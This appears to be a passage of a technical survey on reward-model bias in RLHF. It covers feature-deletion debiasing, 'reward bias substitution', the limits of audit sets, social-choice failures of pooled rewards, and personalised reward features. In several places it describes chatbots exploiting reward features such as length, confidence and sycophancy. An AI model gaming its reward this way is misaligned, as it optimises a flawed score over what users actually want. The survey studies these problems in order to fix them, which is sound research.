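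They tested this on RM-Bench, which has three difficulty levels. The wrong answer has better formatting on the hard split, the right answer does on the easy split, and both answers have the same formatting on the normal split. Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on the hard split rose by 7.3 points, from 46.2% to 53.5%. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy split and 1.0 on the normal split, so overall accuracy rose by less than half a point.

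Most of the loss on the easy split is to be expected from removing a shortcut. But a model that ignored formatting would do about equally well on the easy and hard splits, and the gap between them shrank only from about 42 points to 30, so most of the preference for formatting remained.

The edit was riskier when the researchers chose the features with one reward model and switched them off in another. Switching off features chosen with a Skywork model raised the Tulu model's accuracy on the hard split from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered it from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easy split and from 73.8% to 63.4% on the normal split. Formatting doesn't help identify the better response in the normal split, so the drop there means Tulu had become worse at judging content.

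For comparison, the researchers tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain hidden states from every hidden state. The Skywork model then scored 81.5% on the hard split, 20.8% on the easy one and 52.1% overall. They conclude that debiasing requires sparse features. This seems too strong, since null-space projection doesn't use sparse features and leaves general accuracy almost unchanged. Their subtraction also changes every hidden state by the same amount, whereas a projection removes only as much of the formatting direction as each hidden state contains. But the 81.5% is a useful warning that a reward model can do very well on a benchmark of biased comparisons by acquiring the opposite bias.

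### Changing only the reward head

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, leave the hidden states alone and edit the weights of the reward head. With a linear head, this can amount to the same thing as a projection, because

$$w\cdot\big(h - (p\cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w - (w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h.$$

Their contribution is mainly in choosing the direction and the strength. They train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between preferred and rejected responses, with extra terms in the loss that tie particular coordinates to named attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For attribute $a$, the direction $C_a$ is the covariance between the hidden state and that coordinate. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the new head is

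$$w_a = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C_a}{C_a\cdot C_a}\,C_a.$$

The method uses the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with each one and how much each edit would change the scores. This requires responses from the dataset but no preference labels.

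Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy by 8.3 points on the hard split of RM-Bench, 18.0 on a set of human comparisons in which style and preference conflict, and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. The better of two retraining methods raised it by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points on the same three tests. When Liu and colleagues made a single edit using the autoencoder's own direction for an attribute instead of the covariance, accuracy rose by 0.6 points or less. As with linear probes, the direction that detects a feature may not be the one that affects the score.

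All three benchmarks test for bias, and gains on them could again come from an opposite bias. The limit on lost accuracy partly guards against this. Liu and colleagues also trained two chatbots with the original and edited versions of one reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results. Training on the original reward lengthened Qwen3-4B's answers from 274 words to 331, while training on the edited reward lengthened them only to 285. The edited reward also led to less sycophancy and a quality score of 4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29 for the original. For a small Llama chatbot, the edited reward also reduced verbosity and sycophancy, but quality was the same with either reward.

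### Separating features during training

These edits all require someone to name the unwanted feature. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* tries to avoid this by training the reward model to split its embedding into two vectors, $z^c$ for causal factors and $z^{nc}$ for non-causal ones. The reward head receives only $z^c$. A second head tries to predict people's choices from $z^{nc}$, and training adjusts the rest of the network to make those predictions fail. A decoder has to rebuild the embedding from both vectors, so the network can't discard information. A penalty limits how much information $z^c$ holds.

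The researchers report more accurate reward models, better chatbots, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. But this objective doesn't identify causes. If the accurate answer is the longer one in 80% of training pairs, length predicts people's choices. The second head could use length, so the objective favors moving it out of $z^{nc}$ and into $z^c$, where the reward can use it too. The penalty on $z^c$ may counteract this once the network has learned a better predictor than length.

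### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues raise the more general objection that unwanted features are usually correlated with one another and with quality, so a repair that stops a chatbot from exploiting one feature can push it towards exploiting another. They call this reward bias substitution.

A small example based on their mathematical model shows how it happens. Suppose a reward model gives a weight of 1 each to length, confidence and accuracy, while people care only about accuracy. Across the starting chatbot's answers, each feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Longer answers tend to be less confident, because hedging takes words (a correlation of −0.5), and more accurate, because they leave out less (0.3). Confidence and accuracy are unrelated. If the features are normally distributed and the penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot is $\beta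 = 1$, ideal training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward:

| Feature | Shift with the original reward | Shift after deleting length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 |
| Confidence | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 1 |

Removing the reward for length makes the answers shorter, as intended, but it also doubles the shift towards confidence and lowers accuracy. This happens even though the weight on confidence is unchanged, because the reward for length had limited the shift towards confidence and improved accuracy somewhat.

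Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real chatbot. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on a Skywork reward model's scores, minus $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens, with four runs each at $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
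| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. Confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their pre-training levels in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the decline.

The experiment doesn't show that the extra confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may have given the model less room to work things out. The penalty was also a fixed amount, not an estimate of the reward model's bias. This same Skywork Llama model gave padded solutions lower scores in the maths test, so the penalty may have done more to add a bias against length than to remove one towards it.

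Other evidence supports the premise that these features are linked. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people who had described a conflict online and whom Reddit users had blamed for it. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment.

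### Why a fixed test set cannot reveal substitution

Developers usually check a repair on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and responses such as RewardBench 2. A repair that removes the reward's dependence on length, as measured on that set, is guaranteed to pass the check for length. The repair's effect on the chatbot also depends on how the features correlate in the chatbot's own answers.

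Suppose the three-feature reward, the repair and the audit set stay the same, and only the starting chatbot differs. In each case below, deleting the length feature lowers the average length by 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
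| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Every score a developer could compute on the audit set is the same in all four cases, because the responses in the set and the two reward functions stay the same. This is true even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in the set. Lamparth and colleagues prove their theorem by constructing four starting chatbots of this kind.

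The theorem shows that such cases exist but not how common they are, so audit scores may still be useful in practice. The theorem also assumes that the audit responses come from a source other than the chatbot being trained, as they usually do in benchmarks. With many responses to each prompt from that chatbot, one could in principle estimate the result of training by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, but the responses that training favours may be too rare in the sample for this to work well.

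Lamparth and colleagues also retested a length correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. Over a pool of answers to many general prompts, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers is comparing answers to the same prompt. Among such answers, the correction left all four of the newer reward models with a negative correlation, and in three of them it was stronger than the original correlation. On maths problems, one model's accuracy at picking the best answer fell by 3.6 points.

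### Testing the trained chatbot

The second half of their result is more encouraging, because it gives developers a way to distinguish all four cases in the table. They can optimise one chatbot on the original reward and another on the repaired one, then compare the average true reward and the averages of the other unwanted features. This works almost by definition, since Lamparth and colleagues define the cases by exactly these changes, but developers still learn from it what to measure.

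They recommend either a short training run or picking the best of several answers, using at least two starting chatbots from different model families. Developers should track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and report any change in the scale of the scores, which also affects training.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to certify success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. Another twelve showed that optimised chatbots improved but did not track the other features that would reveal substitution. The remaining thirteen did not measure how the true reward changed after optimisation. None of the 30 measured the optimised chatbot's confidence, even though a length penalty is likely to discourage hedging.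 The BiasReducer experiments come closer to the standard, with two chatbots and measures of quality, verbosity and sycophancy, but their main results do not include confidence.

To run the test, a developer needs some measure of the true reward, and trivia accuracy covers only a small part of what people want from a chatbot. Even a good result rules out substitution only among the features on the list.

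### Losing part of the value

Deleting a feature is unsafe when it is part of what people value, and careful testing can detect the damage but not prevent it. Suppose a hidden state contains one number for padding and one for completeness, and the head rewards only completeness, with $w = (0, 1)$. The long answers used to build a length probe have more of both, so the probe direction is $p = (0.8, 0.6)$. Projecting it out turns a complete answer without padding, $(0, 1)$, into $(-0.48, 0.64)$, which lowers its score from 1 to 0.64. An answer with only padding, $(1, 0)$, becomes $(0.36, -0.48)$, and its score falls from 0 to −0.48. The reward model now rewards completeness less and penalises padding, which previously had no effect on the score.

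Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection: either the feature is irrelevant but the edit was too strong, or the feature carries part of the value. A weaker edit fixes the first problem but generally not the second, because in the second case every reduction in the bias also removes some of the value. To look for the difference, a developer can try several edit strengths and measure the true reward of the resulting chatbots.

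Agreement with the user is probably the hardest case. People want an assistant to agree when they are right and object when they are wrong, so the value of agreement depends on whether the user is right, just as the value of a blunt remark depended on whether the listener had asked for bluntness. In the hidden states that *One Bias After Another* examined, a linear classifier could not cleanly separate agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one. Deleting the direction for agreement therefore affects both, which fits the AllenAI model's loss of helpful agreement. To reward only helpful agreement, the model needs a feature for whether the user is right and a way to combine it with agreement, and deleting a direction provides neither.

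## Can one reward represent people who disagree?

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward to them. Even if the features can represent what each person wants, a single reward may not suit the group, and the fitted reward can reverse a preference that everyone shares.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. In their model, linear social choice, everyone shares the feature map $\phi$, but each person $i$ has their own weights $v_i$. Person $i$ prefers response $x$ to response $y$ whenever $v_i\cdot\phi(x) > v_i\cdot\phi(y)$. The learner fits one weight vector $\theta$ by minimising the total loss over everyone's comparisons.

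In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) apply the same model to written principles. A principle such as honesty takes the place of a person, and its direction in the embedding determines which of two responses it favours. They consider the model more realistic for a few principles than for a large group of people, partly because such a group rarely agrees unanimously on anything.

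### Unanimous preferences, majorities and cycles

Social choice theory provides two conditions for judging the result. Pareto optimality requires the reward to score response $x$ above response $y$ whenever everyone prefers $x$ to $y$. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, if such a ranking exists and the features can express it.

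Sometimes no ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. Suppose an assistant can give an answer with a joke, with a lot of detail, or with both. The table shows how three people score each answer.

| Person | Weight on humour | Weight on detail | Joke | Detail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Dev | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Eli | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Cara and Eli prefer the joke to the detail, Dev and Eli prefer the detail to the answer with both, and Cara and Dev prefer the answer with both to the joke. These two-to-one majorities form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. Each person's preferences are consistent and fit the two features perfectly, but no scores can reproduce a cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score.

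### Reversing a preference that everyone shares

Pareto optimality is a much weaker requirement, and almost every standard voting method satisfies it. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward fitted in the usual way can violate it. Their example uses two features, length and accuracy.

In a simple example, two thirds of people give length a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 3. The others give length a weight of −1 and accuracy a weight of 0. Three responses have (length, accuracy) features $A = (2,1)$, $B = (1,1)$ and $C = (0,0)$. The majority scores them 5, 4 and 0, and the minority scores them −2, −1 and 0, so the two groups rank them in opposite orders.

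The learner receives only the choices, not the scores. Two thirds of people prefer $A$ to $B$, and two thirds prefer $B$ to $C$, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the responses evenly spaced scores of about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The only weights that produce these scores are 0.47 for length and 0 for accuracy. The learned reward therefore gives accuracy no weight, although two thirds of people value it three times as much as length.

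Now add a near copy of each response. The copies of $A$ and $B$ are 0.01 shorter. The copy of $C$ is also 0.01 shorter, but 0.005 more accurate. The majority gains $-0.01 + 3\times 0.005 = 0.005$ from the change to $C$ and the minority gains 0.01, so everyone prefers the copy. The learned reward scores it about 0.005 lower because it is shorter. The copies barely affect the fit, since they mostly repeat the original comparisons, and a comparison between a response and its own copy costs about $\ln 2$ whatever the weights are. (The original proof gives the majority weights of 1 and 1, which would not make the preference unanimous.)

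This example also violates majority consistency. A reward linear in the features could produce the majority's ranking of the six responses, but the learned reward produces a different one. Ge and colleagues prove that both failures can occur with any loss from a broad class of convex functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

The Pareto violation occurs because the learner must score responses by a weighted sum of their features. If it could give each response any score, and every pair were compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit would rank responses by how often they win. When everyone prefers $x$ to $y$, anyone who prefers $y$ to a third response also prefers $x$ to it. So $x$ wins at least as often as $y$ against every other response and also beats $y$ directly, which means it would rank higher.

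### Long differences outweigh short ones

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure using an example with one person and a limit on the size of the weights. Suppose this person gives length a weight of 0.1 and accuracy a weight of 1. Response $a$ has features $(1, 0)$, $b$ has $(0, 0)$ and $c$ has $(-0.01, 0.01)$. The person scores them 0.1, 0 and 0.009, so they rank $c$ above $b$.

The learner must choose a weight vector with norm 1. The person's own weights, scaled to norm 1, rank all three pairs correctly but predict every choice with little confidence, for a total loss of 1.98. Putting all the weight on length wrongly ranks $c$ below $b$, but it predicts the other two choices much more confidently and lowers the loss to 1.32. The pairs with $a$ differ in length by about one unit, while $b$ and $c$ differ by only about a hundredth, so ranking $b$ and $c$ wrongly adds almost nothing to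 the loss.

Without the limit, the learner could scale up the person's own weights until every prediction was confident and correct. Disagreement between people has a similar effect to the limit. If some people prefer $x$ to $y$ and others prefer $y$ to $x$, a large difference in score leads to a high loss whichever one scores higher. The learner then acts roughly as if its total weight were fixed, and it uses most of that weight to fit comparisons that are common or involve large differences.

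### More flexible rewards or more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible rewards can still fail, even polynomials of any fixed degree. In their construction, two of three voters care only about the first feature and the third cares only about the second. Most of the responses lie along a line on which the second feature falls by more than the first rises. The two voters prefer the responses furthest along this line, and the best-fitting reward is $-x_1 - x_2$, which rises along it. This reward penalises both features, although no voter dislikes either. Improving a response slightly on both features therefore lowers its score, even though all three voters approve of the change.

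A polynomial with more terms could avoid this on any particular set of responses, so the construction needs more responses as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights, where the number of responses grows with the cube of the layer's width. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and transformers. Even if it does, the proofs rely on carefully placed responses, so they don't show how often a large reward model would fail on ordinary text.

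Changing the data is more promising, at least in theory. Each comparison corresponds to a difference vector, $\phi(x) - \phi(y)$. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality if these vectors all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, provided at least two voters have different directions. The result covers every pair of responses, including pairs nobody compared.

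The proof relies on symmetry. With such even data, each voter's loss depends only on the length of $\theta$ and its angle to that voter's direction, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. If $\theta$ ranked a unanimous preference backwards, a suitable turn towards the direction of that preference would reduce the angle between $\theta$ and every voter's direction. This would lower every voter's loss, so the original $\theta$ could not have been the best fit.

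Evenly spread directions are not enough if some differences are systematically longer than others. Developers can correct for this by rescaling each difference vector before computing the loss. Spreading the directions evenly is much harder in an embedding with thousands of dimensions, and many directions may not correspond to any change a writer could make to a text. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether an embedding has any meaningful standard of evenness.

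Majority consistency can fail even with perfectly even data, but this may be a good thing. If 51% of voters share one direction and 49% share another, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the 51% completely, and a shift of two percentage points would switch it entirely to the other group. A compromise between the two directions often seems more reasonable.

### Changing the rule

Another option is to replace the loss. Ge and colleagues first tried counting only which response the majority prefers in each pair. This achieves majority consistency, but they prove that no rule of this kind can guarantee Pareto optimality with linear rewards, because it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. When the features cannot express the majority's ranking, the rule has to reverse some pair, which may be one on which everyone agrees.

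They then designed a rule that satisfies both conditions. It gives each response a point for every other response it beats by majority. First place goes to the response with the most points among those that a linear reward can put first while respecting every unanimous preference, and the rule fills the remaining places in order in the same way. This works if everyone's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the shared features. Otherwise, there may be no linear reward that respects every unanimous preference, in which case the rule returns no ranking.

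Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption and measure how far the preferences are from anything the features can express. They add a correction $s_c$, called slack, to the score of each response $c$:

$$r(c) = \theta\cdot\phi(c) + s_c.$$

The method then minimises the total slack $\sum_c |s_c|$, subject to two constraints. The preferred response in each unanimous or majority pair must score at least $\eta$ higher than the other, and each weight must lie between −1 and 1. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method drops enough of them to break the cycles, but it keeps every unanimous preference.

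For example, suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and the group ranks the response with value 1 first, then 2, then 0. No linear reward can put the middle response first. With a margin of 1, the optimal solution has a weight of 0.5 and adds a slack of 1.5 to the middle response's score, so the three responses score 0, 2 and 1.

The amount of slack depends on the margin. With a margin of 0.001, the same ranking needs a slack of only 0.0015, though it is no closer to linear. With a margin of 2, even the ranking 2, 1, 0 needs slack, because the weight cannot exceed 1. Zero slack therefore proves that a linear reward can satisfy the constraints, but positive slack rules one out only if the margin is small enough.

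Slack is also specific to each response, so a developer cannot use it to score new ones. Only $\theta$ carries over to new responses, and the $\theta$ that needs the least slack may rank responses badly without it. In one of Nasipuri and colleagues' examples with four responses, that $\theta$ gets four of the six pairs wrong, while a $\theta$ with the opposite sign gets only two wrong. A second version of their method therefore also penalises $\theta$ for comparisons it fails to satisfy without slack.

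They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups discussing a contested topic. Groups of five people had each ranked four statements. They sampled 500 topics (2,000 statements) and represented each statement by an embedding of 768 numbers. The table shows the share of preferences that each method's $\theta$ reversed.

| Method | All preferences | Unanimous | Majority only |
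|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Least slack | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Least slack with the extra penalty | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

In real data, the standard method reversed only about one in 45 unanimous preferences. Other weights on the same embedding satisfied nearly all the preferences, so the features did not cause most of the method's errors. However, Nasipuri and colleagues counted errors on the same preferences they had used to fit the weights. With 768 weights, fitting those preferences closely is much easier than making good predictions about new statements. The comparison also favours their methods because it counts every majority equally, while the Bradley–Terry loss gives more influence to a 5–0 vote than to a 3–2 vote.

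### Are richer features always better?

The Habermas result suggests that a rich embedding can express most of what a group agrees on. But richer features also reveal disagreements that coarser ones hide. In the example with Cara, Dev and Eli, a learner whose only feature is humour cannot represent the cycle, because the joke and the answer with both qualities have the same humour value.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate these effects. Let $p$ be the true share of people who prefer one response to another, and let $p_\phi$ be the average of that share over all pairs with the same features. The excess loss of a reward is its loss minus the loss of a predictor that knows every $p$. It splits exactly into two parts:

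$$L(r) - L^* = \mathbb{E}\big[D(p\,\|\,p_\phi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D(p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big],$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two rewards and $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first part, the embedding loss, comes from merging pairs about which people feel differently. The second, the agreement cost, is the remaining error in predicting $p_\phi$ from a difference between two scores. The split is exact because a reward makes the same prediction for all pairs with the same features, so only the average share matters to its fit.

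Their main example has the same features and two-to-one majorities as the three answers above. For a score to predict all three majorities, the winner of each pair would have to score $\ln 2$ more than the loser. The differences around the cycle would then add up to $3\ln 2 \approx 2.08$, but they must add up to zero because the cycle ends at the answer where it started.

| Features | Embedding loss per pair | Agreement cost per pair | Total |
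|---|---|---|---|
| Humour only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Humour and detail | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

If humour is its only feature, the learner merges the joke with the answer that has both humour and detail. The detailed answer loses to one of them and beats the other, each by two to one, so every average share is one half. Equal scores predict these averages perfectly, so all the excess loss comes from merging. Adding detail as a second feature lets the learner tell the three answers apart, but the best scores are still equal because the preferences form a cycle. The total loss is therefore unchanged, and the excess now comes from the scores' inability to fit the cycle.

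Dong and colleagues prove that the mean squared error from merging never rises as an embedding gains detail, while a lower bound on the agreement cost never falls. They tested the trade-off on simulated preferences and on real judgements of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. With more dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

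If a larger embedding contains everything in a smaller one, the learner can ignore the extra features and use any reward available with the smaller one. The lowest possible loss therefore can't rise. When the total rises, the likely causes are a fitting method that fails to find the best reward, a restriction on the reward head, or noise in the estimates. In some of the experiments, the scores came from a fixed language model and the researchers only averaged them within groups, so nothing adjusted the scores to the larger embedding.

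Training the embedding and the reward together does not guarantee a good balance either. Dong and colleagues model a process that repeatedly fits a reward and then shifts the data towards high-scoring responses. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss rose. They also prove that the process can settle only when all remaining responses have the same reward, but this follows almost directly from the model, since any difference in reward would shift the data again.

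Using richer features still makes sense for one person with consistent preferences. For a group, it helps only until the embedding loss is gone. A developer could estimate what remains by fitting a separate score to each response in a small set, without using features. This removes the embedding loss, so any excess loss left after a good fit is agreement cost, which a better embedding cannot reduce. The developer needs several people's judgements on each pair to estimate $p$.

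### Several rewards over shared features

The agreement cost comes from asking for one score. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, always giving the first disappoints 49% of them. An assistant that knows who is asking can satisfy everyone. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use this example to argue for personal rewards of the form

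$$r_h(x,y) = w_h\cdot\phi(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $w_h$ the weights of person $h$. This is the linear social choice model without the final step of combining everyone's weights. In the example with length and accuracy, each group's own reward would rank the shorter, more accurate copy of $C$ above the original, so the unanimous preference would survive.

The method first trains a network on many people's comparisons to learn the features and a separate set of weights for each person. The data must record which comparisons came from the same person, but nobody has to explain their choices. For a new user, the method then freezes the features and fits only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, whose loss has no local minimum worse than the global one.

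Barreto and colleagues tested the method with simulated people, using 60,829 training comparisons. They wrote programs to compute 13 features of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs. Each simulated person liked or disliked each feature, which allows $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ possible people. The reward model started from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and had to learn its own features, without access to these 13.

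A version with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of the other choices of 500 new people after seeing ten comparisons from each. Thirty comparisons per person were enough for it to adapt well, and more helped only slightly. The researchers also used the personal rewards to choose among up to 40 responses to a prompt. As the number of responses grew, the simulated people more often preferred these choices to those of an ordinary reward model.

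The features had to be learned from data that distinguished between people. When Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the pooled comparisons and then fitted personal weights to its features, the personal weights did not improve its performance. A likely reason is that opposite preferences cancel out. If half the people like long answers and half dislike them, length does not predict the pooled choices, so an ordinary reward model is unlikely to keep a feature for it. With separate weights for each person, length helps predict everyone's choices.

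The number of people matters as well as the number of comparisons. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population. With a fixed number of people, the bound stays above zero no matter how many comparisons each person makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different person. But one comparison reveals very little about a person's weights, so in practice a developer needs many people and more than one comparison from each.

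Evidence about real people is more limited. Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as substitutes for users, 8 on one dataset and 10 on another, and fitted personal weights to each from 50 comparisons. They kept only the comparisons on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. Personal weights matched or beat the ordinary reward model in most cases. Each substitute already averages many people's preferences, so individuals might differ more than the substitutes did, and personal weights might then help more.

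*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gets its shared features without training a network or recording who made each choice. Luo and colleagues took about 550,000 comparisons and, in each one, subtracted the embedding of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. They then used principal component analysis to find perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most, and treated the top 100 as separate rewards. To adapt to a new preference, they measured each direction's average loss $L_i$ on 5 to 15 comparisons and weighted the direction in proportion to $e^{-L_i}$.

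Luo and colleagues tested the method on five attributes, including humour, scientific rigour and user-friendliness. The table gives the average accuracy after adapting to five comparisons for each attribute. Its result for random directions uses the better of the two kinds they tried.

| Embedding from | One ordinary reward | 100 random directions | 100 principal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
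| Llama 3 8B reward model | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |

One direction in the Gemma model predicted preferences about humour with 96.4% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for the ordinary reward. The embedding therefore contained relevant information that the ordinary reward used poorly. Random directions achieved almost three quarters of the improvement with Gemma, so much of the benefit came from having many directions and a few examples for choosing among them. The choice of directions mattered more with Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary chat model, where the principal directions reached 79.6% and random ones 63.0%.

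These tests concern individual attributes, but a real person usually cares about several at once. Principal component analysis also ranks directions by how much responses vary along them, whether or not people disagree about them, so a feature that matters greatly to a few people but varies little in the data may not be among the top 100.

It is also hard to tell from a few choices how strongly someone feels. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a simple one-layer transformer that reads a person's choices and predicts the next one without changing its weights. They prove that for some people its predictions remain wrong even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times solves the problem, because fast choices tend to indicate strong preferences. The problem depends on their simple transformer, although they describe it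 as a limit of binary choices. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model and the comparisons vary enough, logistic regression on the same choices recovers the right preference weights given enough data. Response times could still reduce the number of comparisons needed.

Personal rewards do not help when one decision has to serve everyone. For example, the groups in the Habermas Machine data needed a joint statement, and a developer has to decide which dangerous requests an assistant refuses for all its users. These decisions still require a rule for combining people's preferences, which brings back the problems described above.

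Personal weights cannot make up for a feature missing from the shared set. If the shared features describe a restaurant's food but not how the kitchen treats its staff, a new user who cares only about the staff will seem to like good food wherever kitchens that treat their staff well also serve good food. If few people in the original data cared about staff, training is unlikely to have produced a feature for it. People with unusual values are therefore the most likely to get a personal reward that leaves out what they care about.
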